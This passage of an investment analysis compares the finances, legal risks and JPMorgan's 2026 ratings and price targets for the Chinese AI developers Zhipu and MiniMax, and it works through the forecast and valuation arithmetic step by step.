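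The company's engineers also learn from the apps which technical problems to work on. An AI companion has to remember what a user told it hundreds of messages ago, and rereading the whole conversation before each reply takes a lot of computation. MiniMax adopted a design that processes long inputs with less computation, and its M1 model of June 2025 could take in up to a million tokens at once. The same ability helps programmers who want a model to read a large body of code.

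It is doubtful that much of the feedback carries over to other kinds of work. Chats with fictional characters teach a model about tone and consistency, but very little about finding a bug. MiniMax built a separate model, M2-her, for Talkie and Xingye, which suggests that users of those apps want different things from its other customers. The apps also contributed only limited funds. Consumer products brought in $53 million in 2025 before running costs, about a fifth of what MiniMax spent on research and development.

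### The two sets of accounts

The next table compares full-year results for 2025, with Zhipu's figures converted at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar. Cash includes short-term investments and bank deposits and, for MiniMax, some longer-term investment products. Months of cash is year-end cash divided by the average monthly adjusted loss, so it excludes the money raised in January.

| 2025 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
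|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB 724 million ($102 million) | $79 million |
| Growth from 2024 | 132% | 159% |
| Gross margin (2024) | 41.0% (56.3%) | 25.4% (12.2%) |
| Loss for the year | RMB 4,718 million ($665 million) | $1,872 million |
| Adjusted loss | RMB 3,182 million ($448 million) | $251 million |
| Research and development | RMB 3,180 million ($448 million) | $253 million |
| Research spending per $1 of revenue | $4.39 | $3.20 |
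| Cash at year end | RMB 2,745 million ($387 million) | $1,050 million |
| Months of cash | About 10 | About 50 |

Most of MiniMax's loss is an accounting effect. Before the listing, its investors held preferred shares that the company might have had to buy back, so it recorded them as a debt at their current value. As MiniMax became more valuable, this debt grew by about $1.59 billion, and the increase counted as a loss even though no money left the company. The preferred shares became ordinary shares at the listing, and the debt disappeared. Zhipu had a smaller loss of the same kind, RMB 937 million.

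The adjusted loss excludes this effect, along with listing costs and payments to staff in shares. It is the better guide to how the businesses were doing, but it makes Zhipu look somewhat stronger than it was. Zhipu's payments in shares rose from RMB 24 million in 2024 to RMB 558 million in 2025, and they are a cost to other shareholders, whose stakes shrink as a result.

MiniMax's adjusted loss hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, although its revenue more than doubled and it spent $64 million more on research. It cut sales and marketing costs by $35 million, which offset more than half of the increase in research spending. The company says that new users mostly found its apps on their own or through friends. Only $52 million of marketing spending was left, so it can make at most one more cut of that size.

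Zhipu's gross margin fell while MiniMax's rose. Zhipu attributes its decline to a larger share of cloud sales, which are less profitable, and to lower profitability in its on-premise work. The on-premise decline mattered much more. Even if cloud sales had stayed at their 2024 share of revenue, Zhipu's gross margin would have fallen to about 44%.

Zhipu was a larger business than MiniMax but had far less time before it needed new money. The listing extended its cash from 10 months' worth to about 27 at the 2025 rate of loss, and Zhipu also had RMB 5.2 billion in unused bank credit.

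The estimate that MiniMax's money would last 50 months is probably too optimistic. In its listing document, MiniMax expected to use $27.9 million of cash a month in 2025, well above its average monthly adjusted loss of $20.9 million. At that rate, the $1,046 million it had available in September 2025, including a little unused bank credit, would have lasted about 37 months. Both companies also planned to spend more on research, which would use up their money sooner.

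### The US Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to send them American goods, software or technology. The department usually refuses one. It argued that Zhipu's AI research helped to modernise China's military, which Zhipu denied. The rule also covers some products made outside the United States with American parts or technology. Zhipu may therefore be unable to buy a particular Nvidia chip even if the US government lets other Chinese companies buy it.

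Americans can still buy Zhipu's products despite the designation, including subscriptions to the GLM Coding Plan. But a large American company might well avoid a supplier that the US government associates with the Chinese military.

Zhipu has responded by adapting its models to Chinese chips. Knowledge Atlas Technology reports that inference on these chips is now about as efficient as on the best foreign ones. That would help Zhipu serve customers, but training a new frontier model on Chinese chips is harder.

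MiniMax told investors that export controls had not materially affected it and that it could replace its American service providers. But it warned that Americans who bought its shares in the offering would probably have to notify the US Treasury under rules on investment in Chinese AI.

### The film studios' lawsuit

On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and other studios sued MiniMax in a federal court in California. They allege that Hailuo produced and displayed images and videos of their characters, and that MiniMax shares responsibility for what its users made. MiniMax replies that Hailuo only responds to users' prompts, so the company did not choose to copy anything. It also argues that Hailuo is a general tool with lawful uses and that it does not profit directly from any infringement.

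American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was deliberate. The studios listed about 500 registered films and programmes, so the maximum would be about $75 million. That is nearly a year's revenue for MiniMax, but about 7% of its cash at the end of 2025. MiniMax considers such an award extremely unlikely, partly because many of the registrations involve the same characters.

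A court order restricting Hailuo could do more damage than a fine, because the product brought in a third of MiniMax's revenue and half of its growth. MiniMax expects that a court would at most require it to block certain characters, which it does not think attract many users. If MiniMax is right, a filter would solve most of the problem, though it would have to recognise thousands of characters under many descriptions. A broader order would restrict the company's highest-earning consumer product in its most important markets.

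Talkie faced its own legal risk because several American states, including California and New York, had passed laws requiring AI chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to guard against self-harm. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, also lets individuals sue. MiniMax expected to comply at a reasonable cost.

### Rented computers and continuing losses

Neither company owned most of the computing power it needed. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax bought $144 million of services from its five largest suppliers, mainly cloud companies, which was 2.7 times its revenue. The largest supplier accounted for 24% of all purchases, so MiniMax had alternatives if one raised prices or withdrew. A general shortage would be harder to work around, because every supplier would have other customers waiting.

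Zhipu became more dependent on suppliers during 2025. In 2024 it mostly leased equipment, which it recorded as capital expenditure. It then switched mainly to buying computing as a service, and capital expenditure fell from RMB 462 million to RMB 75 million. The change made it easier to add capacity quickly but left Zhipu more exposed to price changes. Zhipu lists interruptions and price changes at outside computing suppliers among its main risks.

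Both companies expected to keep spending heavily. MiniMax forecast further net losses "in the foreseeable future", and Zhipu warned that it might not be able to keep investing enough in research. The funding risk was more pressing for Zhipu. Its listing raised about RMB 4.5 billion before costs, less than the RMB 5 billion of outside funding that JPMorgan estimated a month later the company would need in 2026 alone.

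## February 2026: why JPMorgan backed two companies outside the main profit pool

In its February report, JPMorgan expected the lasting profits from generative AI in China to go mostly to large internet platforms, "especially Tencent and Alibaba", yet it gave its highest rating, overweight, to Zhipu and MiniMax, which own no such platform. It was also overweight on Tencent, and repeated that rating on 12 March, according to the investment platform Longport. These views are compatible because a company's shares can be underpriced even if other companies will earn more. But buyers of Zhipu or MiniMax shares still needed a reason to think that the platform companies would leave enough profit for those two companies.

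### Why the platform companies would earn the most

JPMorgan's argument starts with distribution, the ability to put a product in front of people. WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, has about 1.4 billion monthly users. Wallstreetcn reported that people can add Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, as a contact in WeChat, so they don't have to download another app. A start-up with an equally good chatbot has to persuade each person to install it.

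Platform companies can also make money from AI in many ways. Tencent can use it to make advertising more effective or develop games faster, without selling AI as a separate product. Alibaba has connected its Qwen app to the shopping site Taobao, the payment service Alipay, the travel site Fliggy and the map service Amap, so someone who asks Qwen for a raincoat can choose one and pay for it in the same app. JPMorgan expected this to turn more visitors into buyers and raise Alibaba's income from advertising and commissions. If 22 visitors in every thousand bought something instead of 20, and the average purchase stayed the same, commissions would rise by 10% even if no one paid for AI.

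The last part of the argument is that people frequently use these apps to buy things. Their steady requests to the model keep the servers busy and lower the cost of each answer. Alibaba later opened Qwen to sales by partners such as KFC and Luckin Coffee, Digital Today reported.

On this view, a platform company doesn't need the best model. JPMorgan wrote in March that investors were wrong to worry about Tencent falling behind, because fitting AI into what users already do matters more than a chatbot's download ranking. Tencent might gain from a competitor's breakthrough. According to Wallstreetcn's *China's Large-Scale Model Spring Festival Release Kicks Off* (2026), analysts expected a cheaper DeepSeek model to move AI from separate apps into WeChat.

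However, JPMorgan's own work suggests that distribution was less settled than this. In January the bank expected large platforms to spend more on winning and keeping chatbot users, according to Longport. They would have little reason to do so if WeChat and Taobao had already secured those users for Tencent and Alibaba. China's most-used AI app, Doubao, belongs to ByteDance. JPMorgan did not single out ByteDance alongside Tencent and Alibaba, perhaps because it had no listed shares to recommend. Still, costly competition among platform companies doesn't help Zhipu. JPMorgan expected much of the extra marketing money to go to advertising channels such as the short-video app Kuaishou.

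A bigger doubt is whether AI will add much profit at all. If every shopping site adds an equally good assistant, none of them gains customers from the others, and shoppers and merchants get most of the benefit. JPMorgan's argument is therefore a better guide to why start-ups will struggle to reach Chinese consumers than to how much Tencent and Alibaba will earn from AI.

### Structural neutrality

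JPMorgan called the independent developers' main advantage "structural neutrality", meaning that they don't compete with their own customers. For example, a supermarket chain that sells groceries online would depend on a competitor for an important service if it built its shopping assistant on Alibaba's model. Zhipu has no grocery business, and earns more when the supermarket's assistant gets more use. JPMorgan added that independent developers sell their models without tying customers to one company's cloud or software.

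Yet platform companies do sell computing and AI models to outside businesses, and many customers evidently accept the risk. ByteDance's cloud business led the Chinese market for access to models in the first half of 2025, even though ByteDance competes with many companies for advertising and shoppers. Customers probably choose a supplier for its neutrality only when they compete directly with the platform company or when the models on offer are similar in quality and price.

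MiniMax is also less separate from the platform companies than "neutral" suggests. Alibaba owned 11.36% of it in August 2026, and a managing director from Alibaba's investment department sat on its board. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) gives the payments between the two companies, because Hong Kong requires listed companies to disclose large dealings with major shareholders. The limits in the table are the most the two companies may trade in a year under terms they agreed in August, which MiniMax's other shareholders still had to approve.

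| | MiniMax pays Alibaba for cloud services | Alibaba pays MiniMax for API access |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10.0 million | $33,000 |
| 2025 | $75.9 million | $341,000 |
| First half of 2026 | $75.6 million | $502,000 |
| Proposed limit for 2026 | $300 million | $7.5 million |
| Proposed limit for 2028 | $500 million | $33 million |

In 2025 MiniMax paid Alibaba almost as much as it earned from all its customers. In the first half of 2026 it paid Alibaba about $150 for every dollar Alibaba paid it. These payments are revenue for Alibaba rather than profit, but they support JPMorgan's view of the profit pool because they show that a platform company can earn money from AI even when the customer chooses an independent developer.

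They don't make MiniMax a competitor of the supermarket. Yan Junjie controls the votes, and MiniMax compares Alibaba's prices with those of at least two other suppliers. But choosing MiniMax would not fully free a customer from depending on Alibaba. Zhipu has a better claim to neutrality when it installs a model on the customer's own computers, even though Alibaba and Tencent also invested in it.

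### Zhipu's niche: customers that need their own copy

JPMorgan saw Zhipu's on-premise work for regulated customers as a stable base, and its API as the source of future growth. JPMorgan thought the installed models could bring in repeat income. Once a lender has connected GLM to its loan system and tested the results, switching to another model means redoing much of that work. So when Zhipu releases a better model, the lender is likely to stay with GLM and pay for an upgrade.

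Zhipu's 2025 accounts don't show whether this is true. Only 8% of its revenue was subscription-style, but repeat business could be a larger share, because Zhipu would probably record the sale of an upgrade all at once, just like a new installation.

Open weights are a more serious problem. Zhipu's customers find it hard to switch to another developer's model, but they can install the next GLM model themselves without paying Zhipu. Many regulated organisations will probably keep paying anyway, because they want a supplier to be responsible when something fails.

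Knowledge Atlas Technology argued in its annual results that leading the rankings of open models gives it "core pricing power". It expressed the commercial value of AI as the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens consumed. This formula doesn't account for who is paid for those tokens. A bank that runs downloaded GLM weights on its own servers can consume billions of tokens without paying Zhipu anything.

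JPMorgan based its case for Zhipu's API business on GLM-4.7, the model Zhipu was selling when its shares listed. The bank expected programmers around the world to adopt it, since they use models heavily and are willing to pay. It also expected cloud revenue and margins to rise from the second half of 2025. Zhipu's full-year results, published after the report, confirmed this.

This part of the case is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. JPMorgan also thought that models' capabilities were converging, which is one reason it gave distribution so much weight. If convergence includes coding, Zhipu will find it hard to charge more than its competitors for long. The two positions are consistent only if programmers continue to notice, and pay for, differences that most other users ignore.

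### MiniMax's niche: customers abroad

JPMorgan recommended MiniMax largely because the company could avoid the Chinese market. MiniMax sold in more than 200 countries and regions, and the bank saw an advantage in overseas prices that didn't fall with the price war in China. The platform companies' control of Chinese distribution also matters much less when MiniMax sells its Hailuo video tool to someone in Brazil.

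The bank annualized MiniMax's figures for the first nine months of 2025 and calculated that each paying video user brought in about $75 a year and each paying API customer about $8,200. It made more ambitious assumptions for the companion apps Talkie and Xingye. By 2030 it expected 18% of their users to pay, about the same proportion as at the streaming service Tencent Music in 2023, and each paying user to spend $31 a year. In the first nine months of 2025, about 7% paid, and each spent roughly $7 on an annualized basis. If the two spending figures count the same things, MiniMax would have to earn about 12 times as much in payments per monthly user to meet that forecast. The comparison with Tencent Music seems generous, because people who want a particular song have few legal ways to hear it, while companion apps are easy to copy.

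Chinese platform companies also compete abroad. By August 2026, JPMorgan doubted that independent developers could keep much of the value in video generation when competing with ByteDance and Kuaishou, according to Longport's *JPMorgan*.

Politics could close markets that MiniMax depends on. American rules had already affected who could buy shares in the two companies. Zhipu excluded American buyers from its January offering, citing the US rule on investment in Chinese AI, while MiniMax let large American institutions take part. Zhipu opened its July share sale to such institutions too, so the restriction was looser than it first appeared.

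Those rules concern investors, but a government could also restrict the products. Selling in 200 countries and regions gives MiniMax some protection, but probably less than it seems. People who spend $75 a year on video tools are likely to live mostly in wealthy countries, and many of those are American allies that might follow a US ban. JPMorgan's case for MiniMax could still hold if the company lost one large market, but not if it lost several at once.

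### When a small share of the profits is enough

A company can earn a small part of an industry's profits and still be a good investment if its shares are cheap enough. Zhipu's share price a week before the report gives an idea of how small that part could be. On 2 February the bank managing its offering sold shares at HK$246.40, which values the whole company at about HK$110 billion. Suppose that an investor wants a return of 15% a year for five years and that the shares then trade at 25 times yearly profit. The calculation is:

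- Company value needed after five years: 110 × 1.15⁵ ≈ HK$221 billion
- Yearly profit needed: 221 ÷ 25 ≈ HK$8.8 billion

If AI companies in China were then making HK$450 billion a year in profit, Zhipu would need about 2% of it. Tencent, Alibaba and the other platform companies could take 90% and the investor would still get the 15%. If the profit pool were only HK$45 billion, Zhipu would need 20% of it, which is hard to reconcile with JPMorgan's view that the platform companies will dominate. The two halves of the report are therefore consistent only if the market becomes very large. Sales abroad loosen this condition somewhat, especially for MiniMax, because they bring in profits from outside China.

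The calculation also assumes that Zhipu issues no new shares. JPMorgan expected it to need RMB 10 billion over two years, or about HK$11 billion. Raising that at HK$246.40 would have added about 10% to the number of shares and increased the profit needed to HK$9.7 billion. But Knowledge Atlas' *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) shows that in July Zhipu raised nearly three times as much by adding only 4.4% to its shares, because the price had risen so far. It needed the money because it had already spent 93% of the net proceeds of its listing. Investors who bought at the higher price need a proportionally higher profit to earn the same return.

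Finally, the companies have to start making money. In March, JPMorgan said it was critical for gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of sales) to grow faster than research spending, according to Tiger Brokers' *JPMorgan*. The bank pointed to Anthropic, which was earning at a rate of $14 billion a year in February 2026 and still raised another $30 billion to keep developing models.

MiniMax met this condition in 2025, when its gross profit rose by 437% and its research spending by 34%. But gross profit rose by only about $16 million, to $20 million, while research spending rose by $64 million, to $253 million, so the gap between them widened. To close it, MiniMax needs several more years in which gross profit grows much faster than research spending, and competition from better-funded companies makes it risky to cut research.

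JPMorgan's position is coherent, but it depends more on the size of the future market than on structural neutrality. Neutrality helps an independent developer win some customers but does little to guarantee that serving them will be profitable.

### JPMorgan's business ties to the two companies

JPMorgan does not appear among the lead banks in either January offering, which makes it less likely that fees from arranging share sales influenced its two ratings. Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) appointed China International Capital Corporation (CICC) as sponsor, the bank responsible for preparing the listing, and in December 2025 named Huatai, BOCOM International, Guotai Junan and China Merchants Securities as the other coordinators. CICC and UBS sponsored MiniMax's offering and coordinated it with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to TMTPost's *Chinese AI Firm MiniMax Seeks Up to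 HK$4.19 Billion* (2025). JPMorgan could still have had a junior role in selling the shares, but the fees would have been small.

JPMorgan could also have hoped for later fundraising work, since it expected both companies to need more money within the year. But it had no visible part in their July share sales. CICC alone handled Zhipu's. MiniMax's *Completion of Placing of 35,600,000 New Class A Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) names Morgan Stanley and UBS as the banks that sold its new shares and convertible bonds, which together raised about HK$16 billion. JPMorgan had downgraded MiniMax in June, an unexpected move for a bank trying to win that job.

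## The February forecasts: a $1.4 trillion market, growth rates and price targets

JPMorgan's case for Zhipu and MiniMax depended on a very large AI market by 2030 and extremely fast growth at both companies. Accounts of the February report give the growth rates in some detail but contain little about the market.

### What the $1.4 trillion counts

Deep News describes the $1.4 trillion only as the size of the global AI market in 2030. The figure is presumably one year's sales. None of the press accounts say how much of chips, data centres, cloud computing and software it covers, or whether JPMorgan made the estimate itself or took it from a market research firm.

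Several other forecasts for 2030 have a clearer scope. Morgan Stanley's *AI in China* (2025) gives a narrow and a wide estimate for China. *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026) reports a forecast by a research institute under China's industry ministry. MiniMax's listing document includes a forecast for the global model market, and Goldman Sachs has estimated what model developers will earn in China. finews.asia's *J.P. Morgan PB* reports an estimate for AI cloud services from J.P. Morgan Private Bank, which manages money for wealthy clients.

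| Forecast for 2030 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $1.4 trillion | The "global AI market" |
| Chinese ministry institute | $1.83 trillion | China's "core industries" powered by AI |
| Morgan Stanley, wide | $1.4 trillion | China's AI industry, with infrastructure and component suppliers |
| Morgan Stanley, narrow | $140 billion | China's core AI industry |
| MiniMax's listing document | Over $300 billion | The global market for foundation models |
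| Goldman Sachs | RMB 879 billion (about $125 billion) | Chinese revenue from model APIs and subscriptions |
| J.P. Morgan Private Bank | Nearly $90 billion | Chinese revenue from AI cloud services |

The differences come mostly from definitions. Morgan Stanley's estimate for China is ten times as large when it includes suppliers, and the ministry institute's "core" figure is 13 times as large as Morgan Stanley's. The institute's figure for China alone is larger than JPMorgan's for the whole world, so the two must cover different things.

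Morgan Stanley's broad estimate happens to be the same number as JPMorgan's, and some translated accounts mix up the two banks, so the estimates are easy to confuse. Morgan Stanley published its figure in May 2025, nine months before JPMorgan's report, and that figure covers only China.

JPMorgan's investment forecasts suggest what the $1.4 trillion might include. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the bank raised its estimate of global AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. That total covers several years, so it can't be compared directly with one year's sales, but JPMorgan also expected the largest cloud companies to invest more than $1.1 trillion in 2027 alone. Much of that money goes to the makers of chips and servers. If the $1.4 trillion included their sales, the cloud companies' spending in 2027 would already account for most of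 the market forecast for 2030. So either the figure leaves out most hardware, or JPMorgan's own spending forecasts had made it nearly out of date by June.

If it does leave out hardware, the two forecasts are reasonably consistent and leave some room for profit, though not a lot. If the $5.5 trillion of buildings and equipment lasts eight years on average, the owners have to recover almost $700 billion a year, about half of a $1.4 trillion market, before they pay for electricity, staff or research.

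The $300 billion for foundation models, about a fifth of JPMorgan's figure, is the more useful number for Zhipu and MiniMax because neither company sells chips or rents out data centres. A larger AI market helps them only if customers spend the extra money on models and on products built with them.

### The forecasts for the two companies

The next table gives JPMorgan's February forecasts as Wallstreetcn reported them. Net margin is the share of revenue left as profit after all costs, but JPMorgan's version excludes items such as share-based pay.

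| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue growth to 2030 | 127% a year | 138% a year |
| First profitable year | 2029 | 2029 |
| Adjusted net margin in 2030 | 20% | 24% |
| Outside funding needed in 2026 and again in 2027 | RMB 5 billion | $700 million |
| Training's share of computing costs, 2025 | 93% | 80% |
| Training's share of computing costs, 2030 | 32% | 28% |
| Price target | HK$400 | HK$700 |

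Goldman Sachs published its first report on MiniMax two weeks later and also expected the company to break even in 2029. According to Wallstreetcn's *Goldman Sachs initiates coverage on MiniMax* (2026), Goldman forecast adjusted losses of $413 million in 2026 and $388 million in 2027, and thought MiniMax's cash of over $1 billion would last until it broke even. But JPMorgan expected MiniMax to need $1.4 billion in outside funding over those two years. The banks probably disagreed about how much MiniMax would have to spend on training. MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion in July, which fits JPMorgan's view better, although companies also raise money when their share price is high.

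### Four years of growth or five

At 127% annual growth, revenue grows 2.27-fold each year, reaching about 27 times its starting level after four years and about 60 times after five. At 138%, the multiples are about 32 and 76. The extra year more than doubles the result, so it matters that Stock News starts the growth in 2025 and Wallstreetcn in 2026.

Five years of growth would multiply MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79 million by 76, to $6.0 billion in 2030. Four years would multiply it by 32, to $2.5 billion in 2029. Jain (2026) gives the consensus, the average forecast of the analysts who follow the company, as $219 million for 2026 and $5.8 billion for 2030. Four years of growth from the 2026 figure would bring revenue to $7.0 billion in 2030.

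The same test works for Zhipu, but the published consensus is almost certainly labelled in the wrong currency. Bansal (2026), writing for the same data provider as Jain, gives forecasts of HK$3.2 billion for 2026 and HK$46.8 billion for 2030. Bansal's 2025 figures, such as HK$190 million of cloud revenue and HK$534 million from on-premise work, match Zhipu's accounts exactly if they are in renminbi. The table below therefore treats the forecasts as renminbi too, and converts them at 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

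| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | RMB 724 million | $79 million |
| 2030 revenue if growth starts from 2025 | RMB 43.6 billion | $6.0 billion |
| – share of $1.4 trillion | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 2030 revenue if growth starts from the 2026 consensus | RMB 85 billion | $7.0 billion |
| – share of $1.4 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Consensus for 2030 (April 2026) | RMB 46.8 billion | $5.8 billion |

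Starting from 2025 gives results within 7% of the consensus for both companies. Starting from 2026 overshoots slightly for MiniMax and by more than 80% for Zhipu. This favours 2025 but isn't conclusive. The consensus dates from April, when Zhipu's sales were growing much faster than analysts had expected in the winter, so JPMorgan's February forecast for 2026 was probably well below RMB 3.2 billion. If the bank expected growth in 2026 to be close to the average for the whole period, both starting years lead to the same revenue in 2030. *摩根大通：GLM-5.3升级+DeepSeek提价重塑中国AI，上调智谱与MiniMax目标价* (董) reports that in August JPMorgan again measured Zhipu's growth from 2026 to 2030, which suggests that this is its usual period. The best estimate of the 2030 revenue JPMorgan expected in February is about $6 billion for each company.

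To meet the forecasts, each company would need about 2% of a $300 billion foundation model market, which is less modest than 0.4% of the $1.4 trillion market. Goldman assumed a similar share for MiniMax, 2.5% of global revenue from model subscriptions and APIs in 2030, with 5% in its optimistic case and 1.2% in its pessimistic one. In a $300 billion market, those shares would bring in $7.5 billion, $15 billion and $3.6 billion, respectively.

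Growth this fast has a precedent. JPMorgan noted in March that Anthropic's ARR had risen from $1 billion to $19 billion in 15 months, Tiger Brokers reported. But in April the bank doubted that a Chinese company could easily repeat this. It said Anthropic had faced little direct competition at that stage, while six to eight companies would share the same opportunity in China, according to Wallstreetcn's *Soaring 5-8 Times Upon Listing* (2026).

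By then, investors were assuming higher revenue than JPMorgan had forecast in February. At 127% growth, Zhipu's 2026 revenue would be about RMB 1.6 billion, or $230 million. JPMorgan calculated in April that Zhipu's share price implied an ARR of about $1 billion by the end of the year, and MiniMax's about $700 million. A growing company's ARR at the end of a year is normally higher than its revenue for that year, but not usually four times as high.

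Compound growth also makes the forecast sensitive to delays. If Zhipu's revenue grew at a constant 127% a year, it would rise from RMB 19.2 billion in 2029 to RMB 43.6 billion in 2030, so a one-year delay would cut 2030 revenue by 56%. In practice, growth tends to slow over time, which makes the forecast somewhat less sensitive to a delay.

### Why JPMorgan expected training to matter less

JPMorgan forecast a profit because it expected the two companies to need less training relative to their sales. It predicted that training would make up only about 30% of their computing costs by 2030. The bank reasoned that developers had largely settled on how to design their models and would be more selective about training very large new ones. It also expected paying customers to use the existing models much more.

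JPMorgan's forecast of a smaller share for training is compatible with rising training budgets, as long as inference spending rises much faster. Suppose that Zhipu's computing bill grows from 100 to 1,000. Training spending more than triples, from 93 to 320, while inference spending grows from 7 to 680. Training spending would fall only if the total bill grew less than 2.9 times (93 ÷ 32), and the limit for MiniMax is almost the same. With revenue growing 60 or 76 times, the bill will almost certainly grow more than 2.9 times.

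The shift moves computing costs from research and development to cost of sales, where they reduce the gross margin. It also makes these costs harder to cut, because a company short of money can postpone a training run but can't stop answering customers without losing their business. JPMorgan therefore paid close attention to API prices, computing time per request and how fully the companies use their chips.

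An example shows how much of the 2030 profit depends on this forecast. In it, Zhipu spends half of its 2030 revenue on computing and divides that spending between training and inference as JPMorgan expected. The right column shows the result if training costs as much as inference instead.

| Per RMB 100 of revenue in 2030 | JPMorgan's split | Training as costly as inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 34 | 34 |
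| Training | 16 | 34 |
| All other costs | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 20 | 2 |

The gross margin is the same in both columns, at most 66%, but nearly all of the profit is gone. The assumption that computing takes half of revenue is only for illustration. If it took less, profit would fall less.

There are good reasons to doubt that training will become less important so quickly. In March, JPMorgan itself described the industry as a battle for survival, in which any company that stops improving suffers because models differ little and new ones are released constantly. Another reason is that Anthropic continues to raise money despite its high revenue. By 13 July, JPMorgan expected a more capital-intensive phase for foundation models, according to *KI-Modelle im Fokus* (2026).

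Zhipu's summer releases partly support JPMorgan's original view. GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu improved it mainly through post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a large amount of text (pre-training). JPMorgan concluded that a developer can make considerable progress without another large pre-training run. But reinforcement learning, one of the main post-training methods, takes a lot of computing because the model attempts a task many times so that the developer can reward the better attempts. Zhipu can also reuse a base model only for so long before competitors with newer ones overtake it.

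### From 2030 profits to a price for December 2026

The accounts of the February report don't explain how JPMorgan arrived at HK$400 and HK$700. Its later targets for Zhipu are easier to follow. The bank applied a price-to-earnings multiple to its 2030 forecast and discounted the result to December 2026:

Price target = 2030 earnings per share × multiple ÷ (1 + discount rate)ⁿ

In August JPMorgan used a multiple of 20 and a discount rate of 15%, 董 reports. The rate is its estimate of the weighted average cost of capital, the average yearly return that a company's shareholders and lenders require. Counting four years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, the calculation can be run backwards from the HK$1,800 target:

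- Share price at the end of 2030: 1,800 × 1.15⁴ ≈ HK$3,148
- Earnings per share in 2030: 3,148 ÷ 20 ≈ HK$157

JPMorgan's June target was also HK$1,800, but with a multiple of 30, according to 中金在线's *小摩：重申智谱(02513)“增持”评级 目标价上调至1800港元* (2026). If the discount rate was the same in June, this implies earnings of only HK$105 per share. JPMorgan needed 50% more profit per share to reach the same target with the lower multiple.

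| Zhipu | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Price target | HK$1,800 | HK$1,800 |
| Multiple of 2030 earnings | 30 | 20 |
| Implied earnings per share in 2030 | HK$105 | HK$157 |
| Implied total profit in 2030 | About HK$47 billion | About HK$74 billion |

The total profits assume roughly 450 million shares in June and, after Zhipu's July share sale, 470 million in August. They also depend on the discount period. If JPMorgan discounted over three years, the implied earnings would be HK$91 and HK$137 per share.

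Although its target for Zhipu did not change, JPMorgan apparently became much more optimistic about the company's profits over the summer and less willing to assume that investors would pay a high price for them. It raised its revenue forecasts by only 6–10% in August, so most of the increase in forecast profit must have come from earlier revisions or higher margins, unless it also changed its discounting method.

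The June method comes close to reproducing the February target of HK$400. A 20% margin on revenue of RMB 43.6 billion gives a profit of RMB 8.7 billion, or about HK$21.50 per share. At 30 times earnings and a 15% discount rate, that is worth HK$369 in December 2026. The higher revenue of RMB 85 billion gives HK$719, which is another reason to think JPMorgan expected around RMB 44 billion in February.

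The profit implied by the bank's August target is almost eight times the profit implied in February. If Zhipu still had a net margin of 20%, it would need about $47 billion of revenue in 2030, or 3.4% of the $1.4 trillion market. At a margin of 40%, it would need $24 billion. Either way, justifying the August target would take several times the market share needed in February, which was less than 0.5%.

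### How much one assumption changes the target

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the August calculation. The growth example starts with growth of 100% a year from 2026 to 2030, slightly below JPMorgan's forecast.

| Changed assumption | Zhipu target |
|---|---|
| None | HK$1,800 |
| Multiple of 30 instead of 20 | HK$2,700 |
| Multiple of 15 | HK$1,350 |
| Discount rate of 10% instead of 15% | HK$2,150 |
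| Discount rate of 20% | HK$1,518 |
| Revenue growth of 90% a year instead of 100% | HK$1,466 |
| Net margin a quarter lower, for example 15% instead of 20% | HK$1,350 |
| Same profit, one year later | HK$1,565 |

The effects multiply, so a multiple of 15, a discount rate of 20% and growth of 90% together cut the target roughly in half, to about HK$930. An analyst could defend any of these numbers, and growth of 90% a year for four years would still be extraordinary.

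Prices affect the target more than sales volumes do. In June JPMorgan raised its forecasts for Zhipu's revenue from 2026 to 2030 by 7–16%, as Chang and Feng reported, but it raised the price target by 29%, from HK$1,400. Zhipu charged customers more for its new model, which cost about the same to run. If a company with revenue of 100 and profit of 20 raises its prices by 10% and keeps all its customers, its profit rises by half, to 30. If competition instead forces its prices down by 10%, its profit falls to 10.

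The multiple is harder to justify than the discount rate. JPMorgan set it at 20 in August, higher than for China's leading internet companies, mainly because it expected Zhipu's revenue to more than double every year until 2030. But someone who buys the share at the end of 2030 benefits only from later growth. If Zhipu's growth has slowed to 20% by then, the earlier doubling is no reason to pay extra. A company that has just doubled its revenue will often keep growing quickly for a while, so some premium is reasonable, but the size of that premium is largely guesswork.

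Using the same method, JPMorgan set a target of HK$260 for MiniMax in August, which implies earnings of about HK$23 per share in 2030. According to a weaker source, researchreports.pages.dev's *MiniMax (100.HK)* (2026), the bank also used a 15% discount rate for its early June target of HK$1,100. If so, its later cut came from lower expectations for the business, and possibly a lower multiple, rather than a change in the discount rate.

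Other banks tried to rely less on forecasts for 2030. Morgan Stanley valued MiniMax at 54 times its expected 2027 sales, according to Longport. Its main forecast of $700 million in revenue led to a target of HK$930. In its pessimistic case, revenue was 43% lower, at $400 million, but the target was 68% lower, at HK$300. Morgan Stanley evidently assumed that investors would also pay a smaller multiple, about 30 times sales, if growth disappointed them.

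Goldman valued MiniMax with a discounted cash flow model, which adds up the cash a company should generate in each future year after discounting each amount separately. Its price target in late February was HK$1,018, 45% above JPMorgan's, yet it rated the stock only neutral. Goldman thought the stock could be worth from HK$380 to HK$1,600, depending on MiniMax's share of the global market.

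## March to June 2026: JPMorgan backs Zhipu and downgrades MiniMax

Within seven weeks of its February report, JPMorgan had doubled its price target for Zhipu to HK$800 and raised MiniMax's from HK$700 to HK$1,100, while still rating both overweight. In mid-June it lowered MiniMax to neutral and cut its price target by almost two-thirds, mainly because of how the two companies were pricing their models.

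### Coding, agents and the higher targets of March

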